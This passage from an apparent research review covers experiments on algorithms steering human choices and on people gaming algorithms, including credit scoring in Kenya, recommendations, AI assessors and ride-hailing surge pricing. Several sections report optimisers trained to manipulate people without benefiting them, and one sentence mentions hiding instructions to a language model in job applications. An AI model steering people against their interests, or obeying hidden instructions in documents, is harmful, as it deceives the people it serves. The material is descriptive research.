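Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave a planner the task of maximising players' total earnings in a game where four players share a pool that can run out. The pool holds at most 200 units. In each round the planner hands out some or all of it, and each player decides how much of their share to return. Returned units grow by 40% before they go back into the pool. If the planner hands out all 200 units, the players must return about 143 to refill the pool and can keep about 57. A player who keeps everything earns more in that round but leaves less for later rounds.

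The researchers again trained the planner on networks that imitated people. They then put 640 people into 160 groups, with 40 groups playing 40 rounds under each of four rules. When everyone always received an equal share, 5% of games lasted to the end. Giving out units in proportion to what each player had last returned kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and stayed shut out. With a half-and-half mixture of these two rules, 30% of games lasted.

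Under the learned planner, 65% of games lasted, and in just over half of those all four players were still active. Players earned about 150% more than under the proportional rule, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of almost 0.4. The planner typically cut off people who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then brought them back with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

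Koster and colleagues turned the second of these habits into a formula that they could explain to players. The planner divides a fraction *w* of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned, with

*w* = (pool / 200)²²

When the pool is full, everyone gets the same amount. The planner shares 32% equally at 190 units, and only 10% at 180. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this formula as under the learned planner, with less inequality. In a third experiment, players earned somewhat more under a retrained planner than under the formula, but with more inequality.

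Players clearly preferred the formula and wanted to play with it again, although it did not produce the highest total earnings. They also rated it fairer and easier to understand. However, the researchers had told players how the formula worked, and had told those who faced the learned planner only that it aimed to help everyone make as much money as possible. The preference may therefore come partly from the explanation.

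A fourth experiment tested whether the planner's advantage would fade with experience. Eighty groups played three games in a row, each lasting 27.5 rounds on average, under either the retrained planner or the proportional rule. Players earned more under the planner in all three games. Those under the planner had more chance to find ways around it than players in any of the other experiments, but their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell.

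### Steering one person's choices

These planners tried to make their players better off or to win their votes. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the Choice Engineering Competition, in which researchers designed algorithms to influence people without helping them. Each participant chose between two options 100 times and tried to collect as many rewards as possible. The algorithm tried to make people choose one option, the target, more often, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each option. Participants learned only whether the option they had chosen gave a reward.

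An obvious tactic is to put the target's rewards early and the other side's late. In simulations with a standard model of human learning, this produced 55% of choices for the target. A fixed schedule fitted to that model produced 64%, and one that adjusted to each choice produced 70%. Schedules fitted to a different model of learning produced only 52% to 53%. Dan and Loewenstein therefore expected success to depend on an accurate model of the participants.

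The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. The most effective algorithm was RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It relied on the idea that people like patterns they can predict, and used no fitted model of learning.

RaCaS first rewarded every second choice of the target, then lengthened the interval in stages to every fifth choice, and later shortened it again. People who stayed with the target could work out each new pattern and see it confirmed, but if they tried the other side, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. RaCaS placed many of the other side's rewards when the target was also about to give a reward, so few people found them. It left the rest for the last few trials.

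The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. They collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have got by choosing at random. Those who chose the target 40% to 60% of the time collected 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. This is a clear case of steering, since the algorithm met its objective by changing what people did and they gained nothing from it. They also lost very little, because each reward was worth one cent, on top of a 40-cent fee, and the difference between the two groups was therefore 3.4 cents.

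The competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), however, concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that designs based on quantitative models worked best. The two papers are probably compatible, because the competition had separate tracks for fixed and adaptive schedules, and the organisers' conclusion seems to concern the fixed ones. Even among fixed schedules, the advantage of model-based designs may be small. In *Behind RaCaS*, the designers report that their best fixed schedule, which they built from intuition, reached about 64% and was not significantly different from that track's winner.

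Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated this kind of design. They trained one network to imitate people's choices, then used reinforcement learning to train a second, the adversary, to manipulate the first. In a similar two-option task with equal numbers of rewards for each option, the adversary got real people to choose the target option about 70% of the time.

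The same method worked in two other tasks. In one, people had to press a button when they saw one shape but not when they saw another, and the adversary raised their errors by almost a quarter by choosing only the order of the shapes. In the other, people invested money with a partner who decided how much to pay back. An adversary in the partner's role could learn either to keep more for itself or to make the final split more equal, depending on its training objective. An optimiser with enough data on people's choices may therefore not need a psychologist to supply a principle like the one behind RaCaS.

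### Whether people learn without regret

Many results on learning agents assume low external regret, meaning that people earn about as much as they would have by always taking the single best action. This is difficult to test outside the laboratory. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, analysed advertisers' bids in Microsoft's search auctions. They did not know what a click was worth to each advertiser, so they had to infer both that value and the advertiser's regret from the same bids.

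Suppose an advertiser bids $1 and gets 100 clicks a day for $60, and that a $2 bid would have brought 150 clicks for $135. If a click is worth anything from $0.60 to $1.50, the $1 bid was the best of these options and the advertiser has no regret. If a click is worth $2, the advertiser made $140 a day and could have made $165. A researcher who sees only the bids can't distinguish these cases. Bids are consistent with low regret, as those on Bing largely were, if some plausible value of a click would make them sensible.

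Nisan and Noti (2017) removed this uncertainty in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* by running advertising auctions in a laboratory and assigning the players' values. Players with high values kept their regret low, but those with low values bid significantly too much. The method of Nekipelov and colleagues still estimated players' values at least as well as traditional methods that assume an equilibrium, so low regret can be a useful approximation for a whole market even though it is wrong for some of the people in it. An optimiser could profit from people who overbid, because their bids add to its revenue and the usual limits on exploiting no-regret learners don't protect them.

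People can also be steered even when their regret is low. In the Choice Engineering Competition, someone who always picked the same side would have collected exactly 25 rewards. The people who faced RaCaS collected about 25 on average, so as a group they had essentially no external regret, yet they chose the target more than twice as often as the other side. Neither they nor an auditor would have detected the steering by measuring regret.

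Nor do these experiments establish that people are mean-based learners, as the free-fall contract requires.

### Short games and long-running systems

Experience helped the players of the shared-resource game, but its planner was designed to raise their earnings, so they had no reason to resist it. In the Choice Engineering Competition, the algorithm's aim conflicted with the participants'. The organisers meant each person to take part only once, so the 69.8% measures how far RaCaS can steer people with no experience of it. Someone who noticed that rewards accumulated on the neglected side near the end could have collected them in a second session. RaCaS's designers could then have changed the pattern, and the competition did not test which side would have done better.

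Low stakes could bias these results in either direction. People may have followed the pattern because a few cents weren't worth checking the other side for, and a driver with rent to pay would probably check more carefully. But that driver might also be less free to experiment, since an evening testing another area could cost a day's profit. The volunteers also had no contact with one another. Zheng and colleagues told players not to communicate, whereas the drivers at Reagan National Airport had to coordinate to cause a surge.

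In the shared-resource study, the networks that simulated people correctly predicted that the new formula would do about as well as the learned planner, even though they had never trained on it. But the formula blended two rules that the networks had trained on. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that imitations of people can perform poorly outside the conditions they learned from, for example when a whole group shifts from one settled pattern of behaviour to another. They also describe a circular problem in which designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but need the rule in place to collect the data for that model.

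One way around this is to start with a random rule, then repeatedly collect data, retrain the simulated players and redesign the rule. Tacchetti and colleagues report that after about seven cycles, an algorithm found a rule for the common-fund game that was more popular than strong rules designed by people. The process resembles retraining a deployed system, except that each cycle used a new group of players.

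In the 2022 voting study, Koster and colleagues used exclusion lists to stop people from taking part again, so players could not benefit from gaming the system by distorting the data used to train the next rule. Tacchetti and colleagues note that people who knew their behaviour would shape a future rule might try to influence it, and that the training does not guarantee that the rule would withstand this. Ride-hailing drivers, by contrast, work for the same platform week after week, and their behaviour today can affect tomorrow's fares.

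## Experiments with people who know an algorithm is judging them

A lender that wants to account for applicants gaming its rule needs to know how hard it is for them to change each thing it measures. The theory of strategic classification takes this difficulty as given. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured it in a field experiment in Kenya, used the measurements to build a rule, and tested the rule on people who knew an algorithm was judging them.

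The experiment imitated digital credit, in which an app decides whether to lend to people by analysing how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time. Lenders already had trouble with people gaming their algorithms. According to a Bloomberg report, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so their app paid people according to the income, intelligence or other characteristic that an algorithm inferred from their phone use.

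The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made and when, but not what they said or wrote. The researchers established each person's true characteristics before offering any reward for them. Changing phone use, for example by making more calls to look rich, did not change those characteristics, so any change in phone use that raised a person's payment was gaming.

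### The cost of changing a behaviour

The app gave each participant a new "challenge" every week. In control weeks it paid the same amount whatever people did, so the researchers could see how participants normally used their phones. In other weeks it paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Because the rates were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the payments.

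They assumed that the effort of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. Someone who would naturally send *n* texts a week, and who earns *w* cents for each one, then picks the number *x* that maximises

*wx* − ½*c*(*x* − *n*)²

where *c* is the cost that the researchers want to estimate. The best response is *x* = *n* + *w*/*c*. If a payment of one cent per text leads people to send 29 more texts than usual, *c* must be 1/29, or about 0.035.

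Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, found that people could change their texts much more easily than their calls. The estimates for single behaviours are rough. In a simple comparison, paying a cent per text added 24.5 texts a week, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 fewer to 56 more. The most adaptable tenth of people could change their behaviour at least twice as easily as the least adaptable tenth.

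These differences between people cause much of the accuracy loss from gaming. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the optimiser could subtract 29 from every count. If one person sends 20 extra and another sends 40, the gap of 20 texts has nothing to do with their incomes, and the optimiser can't remove it without data on who is better at gaming.

To build a "strategy-robust" rule, the researchers calculated how people would respond to each possible set of weights, and chose the weights with the lowest error after that response. For a rule with a constant *a* and a single behaviour, this means minimising the average of

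[true value − *a* − *w*(*n* + *w*/*c*)]²

where *c* varies from person to person. A standard rule leaves out *w*/*c*. The robust method is therefore a search for the performatively optimal rule. Gaming adds *w* × *w*/*c*, or *w*²/*c*, to a person's payment, so halving a weight removes three-quarters of this distortion.

The researchers limited each rule to three behaviours so that participants could read it on a small screen. These were the rules for predicting income:

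| Behaviour | Estimated cost *c* | Weekly change per cent of reward | Weight in standard rule (cents) | Weight in robust rule (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 18 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The weights on texts sent are negative because high earners in the sample sent fewer texts, other things being equal. The model predicts that a typical participant will send 11 fewer texts and gain 4.5 cents under the standard rule, but send 3 fewer and gain 0.3 cents under the robust rule. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to change.

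### Hidden and disclosed rules

In the final weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that they had a particular characteristic, such as being intelligent or a high earner. The researchers randomly varied which rule set the payment and whether participants could see it. Participants who could see the rule got the formula and a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn. The others knew only the characteristic and the maximum reward.

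People without the formula were bad at guessing what the rule rewarded. Across all the characteristics, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when people had the formula.

The researchers measured each rule's error as the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what a person received and what they would have received if the algorithm had known their true characteristic.

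| Average over all characteristics | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reward for gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's prediction for a disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual error, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual error, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. If an organisation had switched to the robust rule when it disclosed its method, its error would have risen by only 9.3%. An engineer who compared the rules only on the control weeks would have picked the standard one.

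The robust rule's advantage under disclosure is statistically significant when the researchers pool all the characteristics, but for income alone it was 19 cents and could easily be due to chance. The model ranked the disclosed rules correctly but greatly overestimated how much disclosure would harm the standard one. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports in an appendix that the researchers favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed, a criterion that was not in their original plan. Those characteristics may be unusually sensitive to gaming, so disclosure might do less harm when predicting others.

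Phone use was also a weak predictor to begin with. It explained less than 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so a rule for either would have an error only a little over 1% lower than the error from paying everyone the same amount. The percentages may not apply to a lender with years of repayment records.

Secrecy worked better in the Kenya experiment than in the simulations by Ghalme and colleagues, where it often made the lender less accurate. The simulated borrowers could study other people's results. The Kenya researchers never gave anyone a hidden challenge after a disclosed one for the same characteristic, so their experiment measured the effect of secrecy before the rule had leaked.

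### Listeners who shape their own recommendations

Participants in Kenya profited when the algorithm overestimated them. People who use a music or video service usually want its algorithm to judge their taste correctly, but wanting this can also change how they behave. Suppose a user would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a cat video, but believes that watching it will fill the next ten recommendations with cats. If each of those gives 0.4 units of enjoyment instead of 0.6, the user loses 2 units later by watching, so they skip a video they would have enjoyed. A user who believes that the platform counts only likes can watch the video without pressing like.

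In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of planning with a music player they had built. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each one. The researchers told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the goal was to learn what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

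The player in fact chose songs at random throughout, so the music could not explain the differences between groups. On a real platform, a new algorithm also changes what people hear, so researchers can't tell from the records whether listeners are reacting to the songs or to the algorithm.

Among the 657 people in the analysis, those told that likes mattered used likes and dislikes 1.9 times as much as those told that listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure from those who did not. This second result is better evidence of planning ahead. Someone might click "like" more often just because a researcher mentioned it, but nobody told the people expecting recommendations to use the player differently.

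The researchers found no significant difference in the information's effect between participants who expected recommendations and those who did not. If people were planning for their own benefit, the effect should have been larger for those who expected recommendations. The researchers note that participants with nothing to gain may have kept up habits from real platforms. In a survey, nearly half of the participants said they tried to influence their own recommendations. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it.

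A system that treats behaviour as a direct record of taste would wrongly infer that people who heard about likes had stronger opinions about the songs. Similarly, a platform that announced a new emphasis on likes could mistake the resulting rise in likes for greater satisfaction. People who give more likes aren't necessarily gaming the system, since a deliberate like may reveal more about someone's taste than a casual one. But a like given under one algorithm doesn't mean the same thing as a like given under another, which is the Lucas critique applied to recommendations.

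### Trying to impress an AI assessor

Job applicants are rarely told how an algorithm will score them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found in 12 studies with 13,342 people that they present themselves as more analytical when they think an AI will assess them, because they rely on a stereotype that AI values logic over intuition.

In one study, people rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approached tasks. The average was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. The researchers asked the same people again at least four days later. Those who faced a different assessor the second time averaged 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human, so individuals changed their answers depending on the assessor.

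In a pilot on the freelancing site Upwork, the 278 applicants also described themselves as more analytical when the job advertisement mentioned an AI assessor. But they had chosen whether to apply, and the researchers could not guarantee random assignment, so the AI-assessed job might have attracted more analytical people rather than changed how applicants described themselves. Comparisons of ordinary applicant pools have the same problem.

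The change could affect who gets a job. Under a hypothetical requirement to score above 6, 27% of participants would qualify only with the AI assessor. However, some people would cross that cut-off on a second attempt by chance, whoever assessed them.

In a study with real consequences, 1,789 people ranked eight of their attributes, four of them analytical, to qualify for a research pool. When the assessor was human, the ranks of the four analytical attributes typically added up to 18, the total expected if they were evenly mixed with the other four. When the assessor was an algorithm, the total was 16, which means people ranked the analytical attributes higher by two places in total. The effect is small, but it also appeared in three later studies with the same task.

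Goergen and colleagues also changed the effect by changing people's beliefs. When they asked participants to write why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, the difference between human and AI assessment disappeared. When they told participants that it was a misjudgement to think algorithms can't process emotions, people presented themselves as less analytical to the algorithm than to a human. People were therefore responding to their beliefs about the rule, and an employer could not have predicted their response from its algorithm's weights. The effect could fade or reverse as people's ideas about AI change.

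Who adapts most is less clear. In a representative American sample, the effect was stronger among younger people, but the researchers tested more than a dozen traits, so one result this strong could easily arise by chance. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### Writing for a language-model grader

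In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) examined whether an AI grader also changes how people do a task that takes longer than describing themselves. In November 2024 they paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. They told some workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions for interest, effort and accuracy, and told the others that a graduate student would.

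Each caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a $1 bonus. The researchers compared captions only with others that had the same kind of grader, so workers had nothing to gain from a lenient one.

Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, and spent less time on each, 85 seconds instead of 94. PhD students and GPT-4o both gave these captions lower grades than others of the same length, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. These workers were also almost twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers detected mainly from pasted text. Captions written with outside tools tended to be better, so tool use doesn't explain the lower grades.

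The experiment assigned graders to workers at random, but the grader affected how long the captions were. Comparing the quality of captions of equal length may therefore mean comparing different kinds of worker, and it doesn't establish that the captions got worse overall.

Organisations still have a strong financial reason to use AI graders. Grading all the captions with AI cost $11.67 plus a day of a researcher's time, while the human graders cost $6,480, though this comparison doesn't account for any change in the work being graded.

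Evidence from real applications is mostly anecdotal. Goergen and colleagues cite reports of applicants who edit their materials to "beat the bots" and take classes on getting past AI hiring filters. It isn't clear from these reports how many people do this or whether it works. The researchers also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based assessment. Those who suspected an algorithm was more involved reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more, but the correlation was only 0.12, and the suspicion may not have caused the adjustment. Applicants and authors could also hide instructions to a language model in their documents, which neither the caption experiment nor the self-presentation studies tested.

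### When the optimiser responds in turn

None of these experiments included an optimiser that repeatedly retrained on people's changed behaviour, but Björkegren and colleagues simulated one using the costs they had estimated in Kenya. A standard rule performed nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds of retraining, then began to get worse. The standard rule for intelligence eventually did worse than if it had never been retrained.

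They also constructed an artificial example to show how badly retraining can go. When deployed, the standard rule's squared loss alternated between about 4,200 and 1,490 over the first four rounds, while the robust rule's was 6.9. Yet each new version of the standard rule had a loss below 2 on its training data, so an engineer who checked only that loss would have seen no problem.

Retraining can also undo a robust rule, because a performatively optimal rule need not be stable. An engineer who refitted it in the usual way could put more weight back on behaviours that are easy to game, giving people a reason to game them.

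People's methods of gaming would change over time too. To approximate this, Björkegren and colleagues held focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with participants when they enrolled. This approach covers only the methods people could think of in advance.

The cost estimates also treat each person as acting alone, but two friends can raise each other's counts of texts received by texting each other. If many participants had organised this, they could have changed those counts more easily than estimated, and a rule built on the estimates would have given texts received too much weight.

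## Ride-hailing evidence: how drivers respond to fares and surge pricing

Ride-hailing records cover months or years, so they can show what short experiments cannot, such as whether a pay rise lasts. But the platforms decided when and where to change fares, so the changes were not randomly assigned.

### How surge pricing works

An Uber fare is a fixed charge plus a rate for each minute and mile, and a surge multiplier raises it when few drivers are free. An October 2020 draft of Castillo's *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* describes how this worked in Houston in 2017. Uber divided the city into hexagons about 400 metres across and could set a new multiplier for each one every two minutes. A multiplier of 1.6 raised a $10 fare to $16, and the driver's pay rose with it. The app offered each request to the nearest free driver, who had a few seconds to accept and did not know the destination.

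Uber's app shows drivers a map of current surge levels to draw them to areas where drivers are scarce. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018) found in *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver Partners* that seeing this map explained 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves and raised their revenue on surged trips by up to 70%.

Surge pricing also helps prevent a failure that Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2025), in *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, call a *wild goose chase*. When demand is high, few drivers are free, so the nearest one may be 15 minutes away instead of five. That driver spends ten extra minutes driving to the passenger, usually unpaid, and can't serve anyone else in that time. This leaves even fewer drivers free, so pickups take longer still and drivers earn less. A higher price breaks the cycle by reducing requests.

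### What happens after a fare increase

Uber also changes its base fares, usually for a whole city at once. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, used these changes to measure how higher fares affect drivers' earnings. They followed 36 American cities for 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017, and tracked the non-surge price of a typical trip (six miles and 16 minutes). Uber changed this price several times in every city, with more cuts than increases. Cuts and increases had similar effects in opposite directions, so the researchers describe all of them as increases.

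When the base fare rose by 10%, drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6% in the first week. By the eighth week the gain had shrunk to about 1%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The gain faded because drivers responded to it. More of them worked, and they worked longer hours, while the higher fare put off some passengers. Drivers therefore spent more of their time waiting. Their hourly earnings are roughly

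pay per hour with a passenger × share of working time with a passenger

Hall and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in the base fare eventually lowers the average surge multiplier by 2% and the share of time drivers have a passenger by 7%. Suppose a driver earns $30 for each hour with a passenger and has one 60% of the time, which makes $18 an hour. After the fare increase, the driver earns $32.34 for each hour with a passenger but has one only 55.8% of the time, so hourly earnings barely rise, to $18.05.

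Their direct estimate of the long-run gain is 0.7%, with a margin of error that includes zero. Total hours of passenger transport fell by about 2.5%, but drivers also spent a smaller share of their time with a passenger, which implies that as a group they worked about 5% more hours. Passengers waited about 6% less time for a car but took fewer trips, and the researchers conclude that they were probably worse off overall. Drivers probably gained a little, since they chose to work more.

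Extra drivers came in until the pay advantage was almost gone, without anyone gaming the fare. The same happens when a navigation app recommends a country road and traffic fills it until it is hardly any faster. A two-week trial would have shown a substantial pay rise, and a longer trial limited to a few hundred drivers might have shown one too.

Uber may have overlooked this response in its own planning. Hall and colleagues cite press reports about leaked spreadsheets that Uber used when deciding on fares. They contained the kind of forecast that Lucas objected to, a calculation of how many more trips drivers would need to complete to keep their earnings the same, with no allowance for changes in supply or demand.

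The simple planning makes the study more credible. Uber seems to have chosen cities for large cuts by how busy their drivers already were, which the researchers could observe, rather than by private forecasts. They also found no sign that earnings were rising or falling before the fare changed. Still, this was not a randomised experiment, and Uber had little competition in many of the cities at the time. Hall and Knoepfle were employees and shareholders of Uber, and Horton's spouse had been one too, although Uber had no right to review the manuscript.

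In February 2024 Lyft guaranteed drivers in its major markets at least 70% of their passengers' payments each week, after taxes and other external fees, and began showing them how it split each fare. Using data from Los Angeles and two neighbouring markets, Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, estimate that the two changes together raised drivers' hours by between 8.6% and 33.3%, depending on the comparison group. The effect was largest at first and shrank over the next 12 weeks, but did not disappear.

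Li and colleagues also report that hourly earnings rose by at least 18%, but this figure leaves out the time drivers spent waiting for a request. They could observe drivers only from the moment they accepted a trip until they dropped off the passenger. Longer waits offset most of the gain from Uber's fare increases, so the two findings may not conflict.

The estimates may also be too high because drivers joined the scheme by completing a trip in Los Angeles, which people are more likely to do when they are about to work more. The 8.6% estimate is probably the least affected, because it compares regular Los Angeles drivers' hours with their hours a year earlier.

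### Logging off to cause a surge

Besides responding to the fares a platform sets, drivers can also try to change them. In *Hands on the Wheel*, Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) used interviews and forum posts to study how Uber drivers regain some control over their work. They describe drivers guessing how the system works, resisting it, gaming it and switching to other apps. The University of Warwick reported that the research covered drivers in New York and London and 1,012 posts from an online forum. In a discussion about logging off until a surge, one driver warned that Uber would find out, and another replied that Uber already knew because it happened every week.

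Drivers also tried to influence which trips the app offered them. Some disliked UberPool, which adds a second passenger going the same way, so they accepted the first passenger and then logged off. One driver claimed that ignoring UberPool requests for two or three days made them stop.

Interviews and posts can show that drivers used these tactics and what they hoped to gain, but not how common the tactics were or whether they raised fares. Schröder and colleagues looked for an effect in the fares, starting with trips from Reagan National Airport to Washington's Union Station. They estimated demand from the number of seats on arriving planes. Between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., the surges had no apparent connection with arrivals, even when they allowed for a delay between landing and booking a ride.

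They analysed a game between two drivers to explain why drivers might cause such surges. Each driver can either stay online or log off for a short time. A driver who logs off and returns quickly can collect the higher fare before the algorithm reacts, but risks the other driver staying online and taking the only customer.

Suppose the base fare is $20 and the surge fee can reach $10. Let *D* be the average number of customers, between one and two. If both drivers stay online, there is no surge and they share the customers equally. If one logs off, the surge fee is $10 × (*D* − 1)/*D*. The driver who stayed online is sure of a customer, and the other gets one with probability *D* − 1. If both log off, they share the customers equally at the full $30. One driver's average earnings are as follows.

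| Average number of customers | Both stay online | Only the other driver logs off | Only this driver logs off | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | $14.00 | $22.86 | $9.14 | $21.00 |
| 1.6 | $16.00 | $23.75 | $14.25 | $24.00 |
| 1.8 | $18.00 | $24.44 | $19.56 | $27.00 |

With 1.4 customers, each driver earns more by staying online, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay online, even though they would each make $7 more if they logged off together. With 1.6 customers, each driver does best by copying the other, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. With 1.8 customers, logging off pays more whatever the other driver does. Two drivers who had never spoken would both log off, so a shortage can arise without a conspiracy when there are nearly enough customers for everyone.

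Logging off to raise fares is riskier if the higher fares drive passengers away, because a driver who comes back online may find nobody left to serve. A cap on the surge fee can therefore encourage drivers to log off, since they still collect something extra and keep most of their customers. Without a cap, the fee might rise so high that too few customers remain for logging off to be profitable. For this reason, Schröder and colleagues doubt that a cap like the one Uber introduced after the Washington reports would work. They suggest more shared rides, so that passengers need fewer cars, or better public transport, so that passengers have an alternative when fares jump.

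At a busy airport, two drivers could not change the fare by themselves. Schröder and colleagues also simulated 160 drivers who together receive two requests a minute and take about 30 minutes per round trip outside rush hour. About 60 drivers are then on a trip and 100 are waiting. The surge starts only when fewer than 60 of the waiting drivers are online, so more than 40 have to log off before the fare rises.

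The simulation produced repeated evening surges like those in Washington. However, its drivers logged off when doing so was best for the group and enough others were willing to join in. The result therefore depends on a degree of cooperation that 40 strangers might find hard to achieve. The two drivers in the last row of the table did not need that degree of cooperation.

The researchers then compared fares on 137 routes in 59 urban areas, using about 28 million fare estimates from May and June 2019. They separated slow changes, which follow traffic, from sudden ones, which come from the surge fee. Fares on routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai often jumped by large amounts, as in Washington. Brussels and Johannesburg had no significant surges, and San Francisco's were large but rare.

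Similar fare jumps could have other causes, such as a concert ending or drivers leaving for a rival app that was paying more. Even in Washington, the number of plane seats is only a rough guide to how many people want an Uber, and the direct evidence that drivers had logged off came from news reports. Uber's login records could show whether drivers went offline together just before each jump.

### Why drivers turn down short trips

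Drivers can also profit from a surge they didn't cause if they are selective about which trips they accept. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, asked how a platform could pay drivers so that they earn the most by accepting every trip. Economists call such a scheme *incentive compatible*. If demand never changed, the platform could pay a fixed rate per minute of the trip. A driver would then gain nothing by refusing a short trip to get a long one, because the rate would be the same and the driver would lose time waiting.

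This no longer works when a surge will soon end. Suppose drivers normally earn 50 cents a minute and a surge doubles this for the next ten minutes. A driver can take a 10-minute trip now or wait five minutes for a 40-minute one. Taking the short trip leaves 35 minutes for normal work before the long trip would have finished. The platform could double the fares or add $12.50 to each trip, which would cost the same in total across the two trips.

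| Surge payment | Pay for the 10-minute trip | Pay for the 40-minute trip | Earnings over 45 minutes from taking the short trip | Earnings over 45 minutes from waiting for the long trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the fare | $10.00 | $40.00 | $27.50 | $40.00 |
| Add $12.50 | $17.50 | $32.50 | $35.00 | $32.50 |

With the doubled fare, the driver should refuse the short trip, because the long one keeps paying the surge rate for 35 minutes after the surge ends. With the fixed sum, the driver gets the same bonus for either trip and does better by accepting the short one.

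In Garg and Nazerzadeh's model, an incentive-compatible payment for a surge trip of length τ has the form

*m*τ + *z* × *q*(τ)

where *m* is a rate for time, *z* sets the size of the bonus and *q*(τ) is the probability that there is no surge when the trip ends. The bonus makes up for the surge pay that a driver may miss while on the trip. If surges last 15 minutes on average and normal periods last an hour, *q* is 45% for a 10-minute trip and 77% for a 40-minute trip, and it never exceeds 80%. Because *q* levels off, a fixed sum comes close to the right bonus for most trips, and it is simple enough to show on the drivers' map.

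A fixed sum does worse when surges are long. If the surge in the example lasted all day, the short trip would pay $1.75 a minute and the long one 81 cents, so drivers would have reason to refuse long trips. Doubling the fare would then be the better choice. Outside surges, a long trip can also make a driver miss the next surge. If surges pay far more than normal work, no pay formula for normal trips in the model makes it worthwhile for drivers to accept all of them.

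Garg and Nazerzadeh tested their reasoning using 503,383 trips from early 2017 on RideAustin, a nonprofit platform in Texas that multiplied its fares during surges. For each trip, they found another driver who was free nearby and compared what the two earned over the next 90 minutes. Long trips became more valuable to drivers as the surge multiplier rose, but short trips did not. When the multiplier was high, drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip.

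They then recalculated drivers' pay with a fixed sum, keeping total spending at each surge level the same. This made short trips worth about $15 an hour more to drivers during large surges. The calculation assumes drivers behave as before, so it measures the change in their incentives and not their response to it.

Uber has changed its surge payments to drivers from a multiplier to a fixed sum, with an adjustment for very long trips. Garg and Nazerzadeh say their theory informed the new design, and Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and a university. The change matters most where drivers know how long a trip will be. When the researchers were writing, drivers in many places could not see the trip length before the pickup, although some phoned passengers to ask or cancelled when they arrived.

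Lyft drivers became somewhat more selective after they could see how the company split each fare. Li and colleagues found that cancellations rose by about 0.6% and passengers waited about 2% longer to be picked up, while the share of trips that began in busy areas rose by about 17%. Lyft introduced the 70% guarantee at the same time, so the new information may not have caused all of these changes.

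Adding a fixed sum does not stop drivers from staging shortages, because those who log off together can collect an added fee as easily as a multiplied one. This approach also assumes that all drivers face the same formula, but some now receive individually set offers.

### Who gains from surge pricing

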